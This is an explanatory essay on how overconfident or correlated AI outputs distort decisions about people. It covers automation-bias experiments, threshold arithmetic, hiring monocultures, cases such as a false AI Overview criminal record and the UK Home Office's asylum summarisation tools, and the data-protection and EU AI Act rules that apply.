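A model that is usually right can also give people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets this out in a simple model of a recruiter. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and careful checking always leads to one but costs C, which is less than one half. The recruiter gains from checking only when

C ≤ probability that the applicant is good ≤ 1 − C.

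If C is 0.1, an applicant with a 0.75 chance of being good is worth checking, because accepting without a check would be wrong a quarter of the time. At 0.95, a check isn't worth the effort. An AI that reports 0.95 when the true chance is 0.75 therefore leads a sensible recruiter to skip a check that was worth making.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications for a job that required mathematics. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants were better. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI of randomly assigned quality, and knew which kind they had. Recruiters with a better AI were less accurate than those with a worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to select the recommended applicant automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters,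 who could improve on a poor AI's advice when they made the effort. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and the AI gave recommendations without a chatbot's explanations.

In a later experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. The 528 participants chose three of five applicants to interview for each of several jobs. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Previous experience of hiring made no difference. Wilson told HR Dive that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

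The CVs were of similar quality, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a clearly weaker applicant. They also saw only a few applicants at a time, which makes a pattern of bias hard to notice. A recruiter who sees one plausible shortlist has the same difficulty, since each choice can look reasonable even when the choices as a whole are biased.

### When review catches a confident error

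Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports on a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere in which non-experts and primary care clinicians examined images of skin conditions with and without AI help. The non-experts became more accurate on average, mainly because they deferred to a good AI. They also followed it when it was wrong, most of all when a language model explained the prediction, and those explanations made them more confident in their wrong answers. The clinicians were not misled by wrong advice and did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation.

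One of the researchers suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. Two other results fit this account. People who performed worst without help deferred to the AI most, and people deferred more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. But the different tasks may explain part of the contrast, because the non-experts only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had to list possible diseases.

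Physicians who already have a diagnosis in mind can still be misled by a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions before and after seeing the output of CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

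In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, citations were a reasonable guide on average, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others.

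Some studies make it look rarer than it is for experts to give up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and did this in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But those 560 include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. The dermatologists abandoned a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it (17 of 48), but as a share of all assessments their rate would be only about 2% (17 of 736). Time pressure did not make the pathology experts give way more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

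Reviewers are most likely to catch a confident error when they know enough to reach their own answer, do so before reading the model's, and have a reason to doubt the particular case. They are likely to miss it when they must judge by fluency, length or a plausible citation, or when earlier good answers have made checking seem pointless. Explanations don't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

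Predictions about the future are harder to review than diagnoses. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient again, but a lender cannot look up whether a borrower will repay next year. The lender can still check that the recorded income is correct, or ask about something the file leaves out. A reviewer who sees only the model's score and the file it was based on has little basis for rejecting the score, so the reviewer's agreement adds little evidence that the score is right.

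## How an overconfident score changes a decision

A score affects a person only when someone acts on it. Suppose a hospital must decide which patients should get a drug with serious side effects. It can go wrong by treating a patient who doesn't have the disease or by leaving a patient who has it untreated. Let A be the cost of acting wrongly and N the cost of wrongly not acting. If a patient has the disease with probability p, treating her costs (1 − p)A on average and not treating her costs pN. Treating is the better choice when (1 − p)A is less than pN, which rearranges to

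p > A / (A + N).

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the cutoff that Cruz and colleagues used. If treating someone wrongly is four times as bad as wrongly not treating them, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Setting A = k and N = 1 gives the rule for when a model should guess if a wrong answer loses k points.

A model can estimate p, but people have to choose A and N, and the choice depends on whose losses count. A lender that counts only its own losses, and not those of rejected applicants who would have repaid, will set a high threshold for granting loans, because a default costs it far more than a missed customer.

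### Scores on the wrong side of the threshold

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.9 probability of having a disease, but only 600 of them have it. The hospital's treatment threshold is 0.8, so it treats everyone.

| | If the scores were right | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 900 | 600 |
| Patients treated wrongly | 100 | 400 |
| Cost of treating everyone (4 units per mistake) | 400 | 1,600 |
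| Cost of treating nobody (1 unit per mistake) | 900 | 600 |

The hospital applied the rule correctly but used the wrong probability. It expected treatment to save 500 units compared with treating nobody, but treatment costs 1,000 units more and harms 400 people instead of 100.

If t is the threshold and q is the share of patients who really have the disease, the extra cost of treating each patient is

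(1 − q)A − qN = (A + N)(t − q).

In this example, the loss is 5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or one unit per patient. Overconfidence does no harm when the score and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. If the model had given a score of 0.95 when the true probability was 0.85, both would be above the threshold and treatment would still be right. The largest losses occur when the score is on one side of the threshold and the true probability is far on the other side.

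A score can also be too low. If missing a blocked artery is four times as bad as an unnecessary examination, the threshold for examining a patient is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. A patient with a 0.3 chance of a blockage should be examined, but if a model's score for her is 0.1, she would be sent home.

Some decisions have a fixed number of places instead of a threshold. An employer with 25 interviews to offer will choose the same 25 applicants even if every score is 0.3 too high. Inflated scores change that decision only if they are more inflated for some applicants than for others.

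### Many false alarms for a rare outcome

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the outcome is rare. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, detects 90% of those who have the outcome and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the results for two base rates.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
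| Wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| All flagged | 5,850 | 13,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 67% |

A manager who hears that the model "catches 90% of cases" might assume that a flagged person is 90% likely to have the outcome. At a base rate of 1%, the probability is 15%. With the hospital's costs, acting on all 5,850 flags would cost 19,800 units, while ignoring them would cost 900. The share of correct flags would reach the 0.8 threshold only if the model wrongly flagged no more than 225 of the 99,000 people without the outcome, or about 0.2%.

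The table also shows what can happen when a tool is used in a new place. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, so its cutoffs lead courts to detain too many people.

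### Mistakes about people who were turned away

A lender finds out that it granted a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but it usually never finds out that it refused a good borrower. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because outcomes (the "labels" in the data) exist only for the people whom earlier decisions selected.

Suppose a lender accepts everyone with at least a 0.5 chance of repaying. A model gives 500 applicants a 0.9 chance and another 500 a 0.2 chance, but the true chances are 0.7 and 0.6.

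| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments the scores imply | 450 | 100 |
| Repayments if all received loans | 350 | 300 |
| What the lender observes | 350 | Nothing |

The lender should have accepted all 1,000. But it sees only half of the model's error, the 100 defaults beyond what it expected, and may respond by raising its cutoff. It would then refuse even more good borrowers.

Training on such records also leaves out how rejected applicants would have done. Wang and colleagues point out that Upstart, an American lender, has default data only for people who received loans, and that HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, trains its models on people employers have already hired.

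Ranking can make an early mistake permanent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a recruitment platform on which the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate. The platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile, so no later recruiter can correct the error. An algorithm could boost candidates it has little data on, but each recruiter wants the best candidate now and gains little from testing uncertain ones for others.

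### Predictions that affect their own outcomes

Even a complete record can mislead when the prediction has changed what happened. Researchers call this performative prediction. Wang and colleagues give the example of lending, where a borrower charged a higher rate may be less likely to repay.

Suppose 100 borrowers each have a 10% chance of default at the ordinary interest rate, but a model puts it at 30%. The lender charges them a higher rate, and the higher payments raise the chance to 25%. About 25 borrowers default, when only about ten would have at the ordinary rate. A calibration test would compare the predicted 30% with the observed 25%, so the model would look nearly right even though its estimate for the ordinary rate was 20 percentage points too high.

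Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate without treatment, and doctors then treat her successfully, the warning looks like a false alarm. Records like these can make a later model too optimistic, as in child welfare. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated people with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had been more likely to put them in intensive care, where better care had lowered their risk.

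Analysts can sometimes avoid this by training only on people who did not get the treatment. This works if the recorded facts cover everything that affected both the earlier decision and the outcome, and if some similar people went untreated. But Zhang and Coston found that language models often described the problem without solving it. When the prompt gave no hint, 57% of the newest models' responses about child welfare acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes but included code that did not account for this effect.

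### The same mistake at every employer

One wrong rejection matters less if the next employer judges the applicant afresh. Suppose ten employers each have a 0.3 chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her with probability

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 times in a million. If all ten use the same model and the same information, one error decides every application, and the probability is 0.3.

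Good applicants get an average of three wrong rejections each, whether employers make independent errors or share a model. With independent errors, most good applicants get a few. With a shared model, 70% get none and 30% get ten. An employer that checks only its own error rate would see no difference.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used models from one company, pymetrics, to score applicants on how they played online games. The models advised against 41.8% of applications on average. If those recommendations had been independent of one another, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been advised against for all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, the models advised against 4% for all ten, compared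 with about 0.02% if the recommendations had been independent at the average rate.

When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation with a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier study of fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, by contrast, rejections fitted the pattern expected from independent decisions.

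The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster, but the researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the rejections were mistakes. A person unsuited to all four jobs should be rejected from all four. The models were also not language models, and they reused a person's game results for up to 330 days.

### How similar different models' errors are

Employers could avoid sharing one model by buying from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

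| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models will sometimes agree on a wrong answer because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

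The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Again, some of these applicants may have been poor candidates.

Later studies mostly point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors by human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation between different small models was 0.59 on questions that asked for rough numerical estimates. A standard formula turns a correlation r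 among n answers into an equivalent number of independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 provide about as much evidence as 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, the three forecasters provide about as much as 1.2. When three chatbots give a doctor the same diagnosis, their agreement may add little evidence, even if the doctor may feel that two of them have confirmed the first.

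The correlation between models varies with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 among most of the models tested on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. On the forecasting questions, the correlation between those two was 0.74. A hospital that wants to use a second model to check the first would have to measure how often both models fail together on its own cases.

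Instruction tuning may make models more alike. *Monocultural Biases* tests ten open models on invented applicants, each compared with a rival for the same job. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen between the two at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for instruction-tuned ones.

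Much of this increase probably came from better judgment, since the tuned models gave more weight to how well applicants' skills and experience fitted the job. But age also affected their decisions. They excluded 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35, even though versions of the same applicant differed only in name and graduation date.

### Whether shared models leave more people out

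Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger of shared models in hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job whether the employers use one model or 90, although sharing a model changes which ten. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere will move down the list, so it may still hire someone another employer rejected. Employers also have a reason to look for good applicants whom everyone else's model has overlooked.

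A second simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues supports part of this argument. It had 60 applicants and 30 jobs, so half the applicants went without a job under every system. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. But employers using a single randomly chosen model were less likely to hire the best applicants, as judged by human raters. Employers did best with the newest models from several companies.

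The argument depends on the number of places being fixed. It works less well for diagnoses, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't stop another from being diagnosed correctly. If every hospital in a city relies on a model that misses the same unusual kind of heart attack, more patients go untreated than if the hospitals made different mistakes. Loans are in between, since a lender can usually find money for another good borrower. Even in hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, a shared error still harms a qualified person if it keeps them at the bottom of every list.

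### The case against deciding by prediction

Better calibration would reduce many of these errors, but Wang and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to justify predictive optimization. This is their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 examples and studied eight closely, including tools for lending, hiring and pre-trial detention. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence that each applied to all eight.

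Some of the objections would remain even if every score were accurate. One is that a prediction doesn't show whether acting on it will help. Suppose two students each have a 0.8 chance of leaving a university, one because she is failing her courses and the other because she is moving to another city. Tutoring may keep the first student but be wasted on the second. The threshold rule treats them the same because it is based on the assumption that acting prevents the harm.

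A model can also make accurate predictions about the wrong outcome. Employers want good colleagues, but a model may predict sales because sales are easy to count. An employer that hires the applicants with the highest predicted sales may end up with staff who are rude to customers and unhelpful to one another.

Predictions can also give people bad incentives. A proposed American scheme would have given donated kidneys to the patients who, according to a formula, would live longest after a transplant. Younger patients would have scored better, so delaying the need for a transplant would have lowered a patient's score, and people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to protect their remaining kidney function. This was one reason the proposal failed.

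Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat such a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how the system avoids these problems. A language model that predicts whether a borrower will repay fits their definition. Its developer may have even less evidence than the maker of a specialised lending tool, because nobody trained the model on that lender's outcomes. A diagnosis doesn't fit the definition because it concerns something already true.

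### Comparing people and models on the same terms

Human judgment has many of the same faults. A manager doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed either, and a high interest rate makes repayment harder whether a person or a model sets it. People can also share the same errors. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. Wang and colleagues, including Narayanan, accept that human judgment can be inconsistent, biased and expensive. Narayanan adds in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that traditional interviews "are not very effective either".

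A fair comparison would test people and models on the same cases and count the same harms. Suppose a doctor examines the 1,000 patients from the hospital example and treats 500 of them, 400 with the disease and 100 without it.

| Decision | Right | Treated wrongly | Wrongly untreated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model and treat everyone | 600 | 400 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Follow the doctor | 700 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
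| Treat nobody | 400 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The doctor does much better than the overconfident model but no better than treating nobody, even though she is right far more often. A recalibrated model that gave every patient a 0.6 chance would lead the hospital to treat nobody, so it would match her results at lower expense. The hospital would miss this if it compared only how often each was right.

Narayanan notes that people can object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, even if the scores show no racial disparity. He presents this as an open question worth debating. The same objection would apply to a judge who detained someone on a hunch, so showing that a model predicts better than the judge would not answer it.

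Besides relying on a person or a model, an institution can use fixed rules, such as an income limit for a benefit, which people can check in advance. Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. An employer could use one when a model scores two qualified applicants at 81 and 80 and there is no evidence that the difference is meaningful. If other employers also used lotteries, their draws would be independent, so an applicant who lost one would have a fresh chance in the next. Wang and colleagues think lotteries may be unsuitable for decisions such as bail, where people in the same position have a stronger claim to the same treatment.

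## Documented decisions about people and how they can be challenged

Few confident errors about real people become public, because those affected seldom see what the model wrote and its readers seldom know that it is wrong. Four cases since 2023 are documented well enough to trace an error to a decision, or close to one. None involved a risk score. In Texas, a chatbot gave baseless answers about whether students had cheated. In Canada, a search engine displayed a false criminal record for a musician. In Australia and the UK, officials used models to write up facts about a child and about asylum seekers, and some of the text was wrong or incomplete. ChatGPT carries a general notice that it can make mistakes, but the accounts of these cases mention no warning about any particular statement.

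### A class, a concert and a court report

In May 2023, an agriculture instructor at a Texas university pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments* reports that it answered yes for every one. The instructor tested each paper twice, but a second answer from the same model adds little evidence. ChatGPT cannot reliably identify text it generated, as The Hill's *Professor attempts to fail students after falsely accusing them of using ChatGPT* (2023) points out, and it also answered yes for sentences that a Forbes writer had written himself. Each student had either cheated or not before the instructor asked, but the model had no information about which and answered as if it did.

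The instructor told the class that everyone would get an incomplete grade. Texas A&M University-Commerce confirmed that some students had received a temporary incomplete, but said that nobody had failed or missed graduation because of it. Some students sent in time-stamped drafts to show that they had written their own work, and several soon cleared their names. One admitted using ChatGPT in the course and several others chose to write a new assignment, so it is unclear how many of the accusations were false. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reports that the instructor later reversed his position.

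In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading a false criminal record in an "AI Overview", the generated text that Google often puts above its search results. MacIsaac told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that the overview falsely described him as having convictions for sexual assault and internet luring and being on the national sex offender registry. He later learned that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation apologised publicly and, according to MacIsaac, so did Google.

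The effect on a decision is clearest in this case because the First Nation showed MacIsaac the summary when it cancelled, which is also how he found the error. If the organisers had quietly booked someone else, he would have had no reason to look for it.

A child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report on a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but it also treated the doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The model had not invented the doll, but the report badly misjudged its significance, and the error reached a court. The text played down the danger to the child, according to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the state's information commissioner.

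The worker claimed to have checked ChatGPT's output, and a team manager approved the report, but neither caught the contradiction. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The court had already removed the child from the parents under interim orders, and OVIC concluded that the faulty report had not changed any decision by the department or the court.

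The lawyer became suspicious partly because of the report's style, so a better-written report with the same error might have gone unnoticed. A departmental review found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 cases that the worker's unit had handled over one year, but the department could not see what its staff had typed into the chatbot. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child-protection staff until November 2026.

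### Two tools for deciding asylum claims

In these three cases, individuals chose to use a general product. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, routinely uses language models in handling asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, for the caseworkers who decide claims. Its Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising official notes on the countries that people have fled. All asylum decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026.

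*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o. The Home Office has publicly referred only to "a Large Language Model", according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

Neither tool predicts whether a claimant is telling the truth. But a summary has to leave facts out, and leaving a fact out implies that it is unimportant. Suppose a man tells his interviewer that he received a threat and that the people who made it killed his brother a week later. If the summary mentions only the threat, it will read just as smoothly, and the caseworker may underestimate the danger of sending him home.

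The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools in 2024. Technical specialists read every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers who used the remaining summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Six of the 26 users who responded to a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so doubtful statements were slow to check.

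Sampled decisions made with and without ACS passed the Home Office's quality checks at similar rates, so the evaluation concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot could not show what caseworkers do when they receive a bad one. The caseworkers interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced them, which is weak evidence against automation bias. The evaluation relied on users' opinions to assess the accuracy of APS. Of these users, 79% were confident that its answers matched the official notes and 5% were not.

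### What the live checks found

In April 2026, an MP asked about the tools' error rates. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. Figures from live use came out later, largely thanks to Open Rights Group and two MPs. Between April and July, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them. They rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30 of them, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

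| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before caseworkers used them | 203 |
| Judged faulty | 9% | 22% at the first check, 15% after the second |
| Grounds | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

The live figures may show a higher error rate, as Open Rights Group takes them to, but the two checks used different standards. A live summary can fail for being unhelpful even if everything in it is true, which would raise the failure rate. But Illingworth found that a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score, which covers whether it left out the most important facts. A summary that omits the killing of the man's brother could therefore pass if the checker still found it useful and consistent.

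Open Rights Group estimates that the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced, so the estimate compares the 203 checks with the roughly 70,000 cases it handled in those four months. The sample is large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If the experts chose the summaries at random, the true rate of failure at the first check was probably between 17% and 28%. But checking a sample does not help claimants whose summaries go unchecked. If ACS produced 70,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, the experts found 30 of the 10,500 faulty ones.

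The Home Office's other checks are unlikely to find many of the remaining errors. Norris told Parliament that regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted with a claim, which does not test the summary. Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Norris also told MPs that caseworkers had received comprehensive training on APS and that experts were still testing it. In August, his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that this testing had stopped.

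### How much depends on the caseworker

Ministers rely mainly on the caseworker to catch errors. Norris told MPs that decision-makers must read all the evidence and cannot use ACS to decide a claim. Illingworth argues that this conflicts with the time savings, because the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript. Users described the summary as a refresher, however, so they may have read the transcript in full once and saved time when they came back to it. The evaluation does not report how much of each transcript they read.

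*An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives reason to doubt that caseworkers are a dependable safeguard. It covers June to December 2025 and found that only 54% of decisions in the main adult units had met the quality standard over the previous year, against a target of 75%. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. Many decision-makers were stressed, and those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. ACS did not cause these problems, which came before its full rollout, and a good summary might help an inexperienced caseworker. But a caseworker under pressure to finish has little time to compare a summary with 50 pages of transcript.

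The inspector also found that APS varied in reliability, and that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office did not permit Copilot for this work. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these incidents.

Claimants are in the best position to notice an error, because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but according to Illingworth they do not see the summary. The Home Office also does not tell them that one exists. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its process or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

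Some summaries are faulty and the checks on them are limited, so there is a risk of wrong decisions. This evidence does not show that a caseworker has wrongly refused anyone because of a summary. Such a case would be hard to find, because the claimant does not see the summary and the caseworker may not notice what is missing from it.

An outside inspection could compare summaries, transcripts and decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics but has not confirmed an investigation. The Home Office responded that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

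### Correcting a fact, a summary or a prediction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. Anyone can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. It must also correct inaccurate data and fill gaps that make the data misleading.

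These rights work best against a false fact, such as an invented prison sentence, because the person can prove the mistake and the organisation must then correct it. Summaries are harder to challenge because people can disagree about what is important enough to include. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in 2014, when it ruled in a case about Dutch residence permits that facts about an applicant in an official's internal note are the applicant's personal data, although the official's legal analysis is not. By the same reasoning, an asylum seeker should be able to ask for the facts in an ACS summary and have a serious omission corrected.

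A prediction is much harder to correct than a fact, because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator accepts that predictions need not always be right, but advises organisations to record them as statistically informed guesses, not facts. A borrower can still correct the information behind a credit score, such as an out-of-date salary, and ask the lender to recalculate the score.

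The rights to access and correct personal data apply even if a human makes the final decision, but they are of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to correct. An asylum seeker who asked for all their personal data might discover a summary by chance, though UK law lets the Home Office withhold data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control. Correcting the data after a refusal also does not reverse the decision.

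Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* summarises a legal opinion by three barristers, which the group commissioned and published in March 2026. The barristers considered the failure to tell claimants about the use of AI "likely to be unlawful" because it is unfair, and saw a possible breach of data-protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries. The opinion is not a court ruling, and the group wants the tools banned. But according to the group, the Home Office has confirmed one of the criticisms, that it did not follow the government's own AI Playbook.

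A regulator can act even if the people affected have not complained. In Victoria, the department discovered the problem and reported itself to OVIC, which found a serious breach of the state's rule on accurate personal information. This could happen without the child or the parents knowing about ChatGPT, but someone in the department had to know.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. It must also protect the person's interests, usually by offering a human review and a chance to contest the result.

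A lender could try to get around this rule by having an employee approve every score and then arguing that a human had made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it kept the details secret and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

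The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise borrowers could be left without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to scores from a language model, although SCHUFA's did not come from one. If an employer nearly always rejects applicants who get a low score from a model, the scoring may count as an automated decision even though a recruiter sends the rejection. This would be hard to prove, because only the employer knows how often its recruiters overrule the model, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that they checked carefully and the model was usually right.

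The SCHUFA ruling is less useful for challenging summaries. An ACS summary contains no probability and recommends no outcome, so a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning considerably to treat the summary as a decision. UK courts are also not bound by the ruling, which came after the UK left the EU. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions. It keeps safeguards for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", but the Home Office says trained caseworkers decide every claim. To challenge that, a claimant would need to know how much of the transcript the caseworker had read.

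Someone who is subject to an automated decision can ask how it was made. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their data, and suggested that it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result.

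Such an explanation could mislead if the score came from a language model. An employer might tell an applicant that another year's experience would have raised her above a rival. But Chen and Xiao's test showed that a different layout can also change the order of two applicants, even when their experience stays the same, so the explanation could be true but omit how unstable the ranking was.

### EU duties that do not apply yet

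The EU's AI Act is broader because it also covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the examination of asylum claims. Organisations that use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are using it. This would help a job applicant who would not otherwise know that a model was involved, even if a recruiter made the final choice.

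But that duty is not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, some tools may be exempt from the duties, because the Act makes an exception for certain systems that only do preparatory work and do not materially influence the decision. A developer could describe a summarising tool this way, much as the Home Office describes ACS as an aid that makes no decisions. Whether the exception applied would depend on how much the summary influenced the caseworker, which the Home Office's pilot did not establish. The Act does not bind the Home Office, because the UK is outside the EU.

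### Suing over a false statement

MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026, arguing that the AI Overview was defectively designed and that Google should have known it could produce false information. The case could have tested whether a company must pay for the harm done by a false AI summary, but he ended it on July 29, before a court had tested any of his claims (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The notice ending the suit gave no reason.

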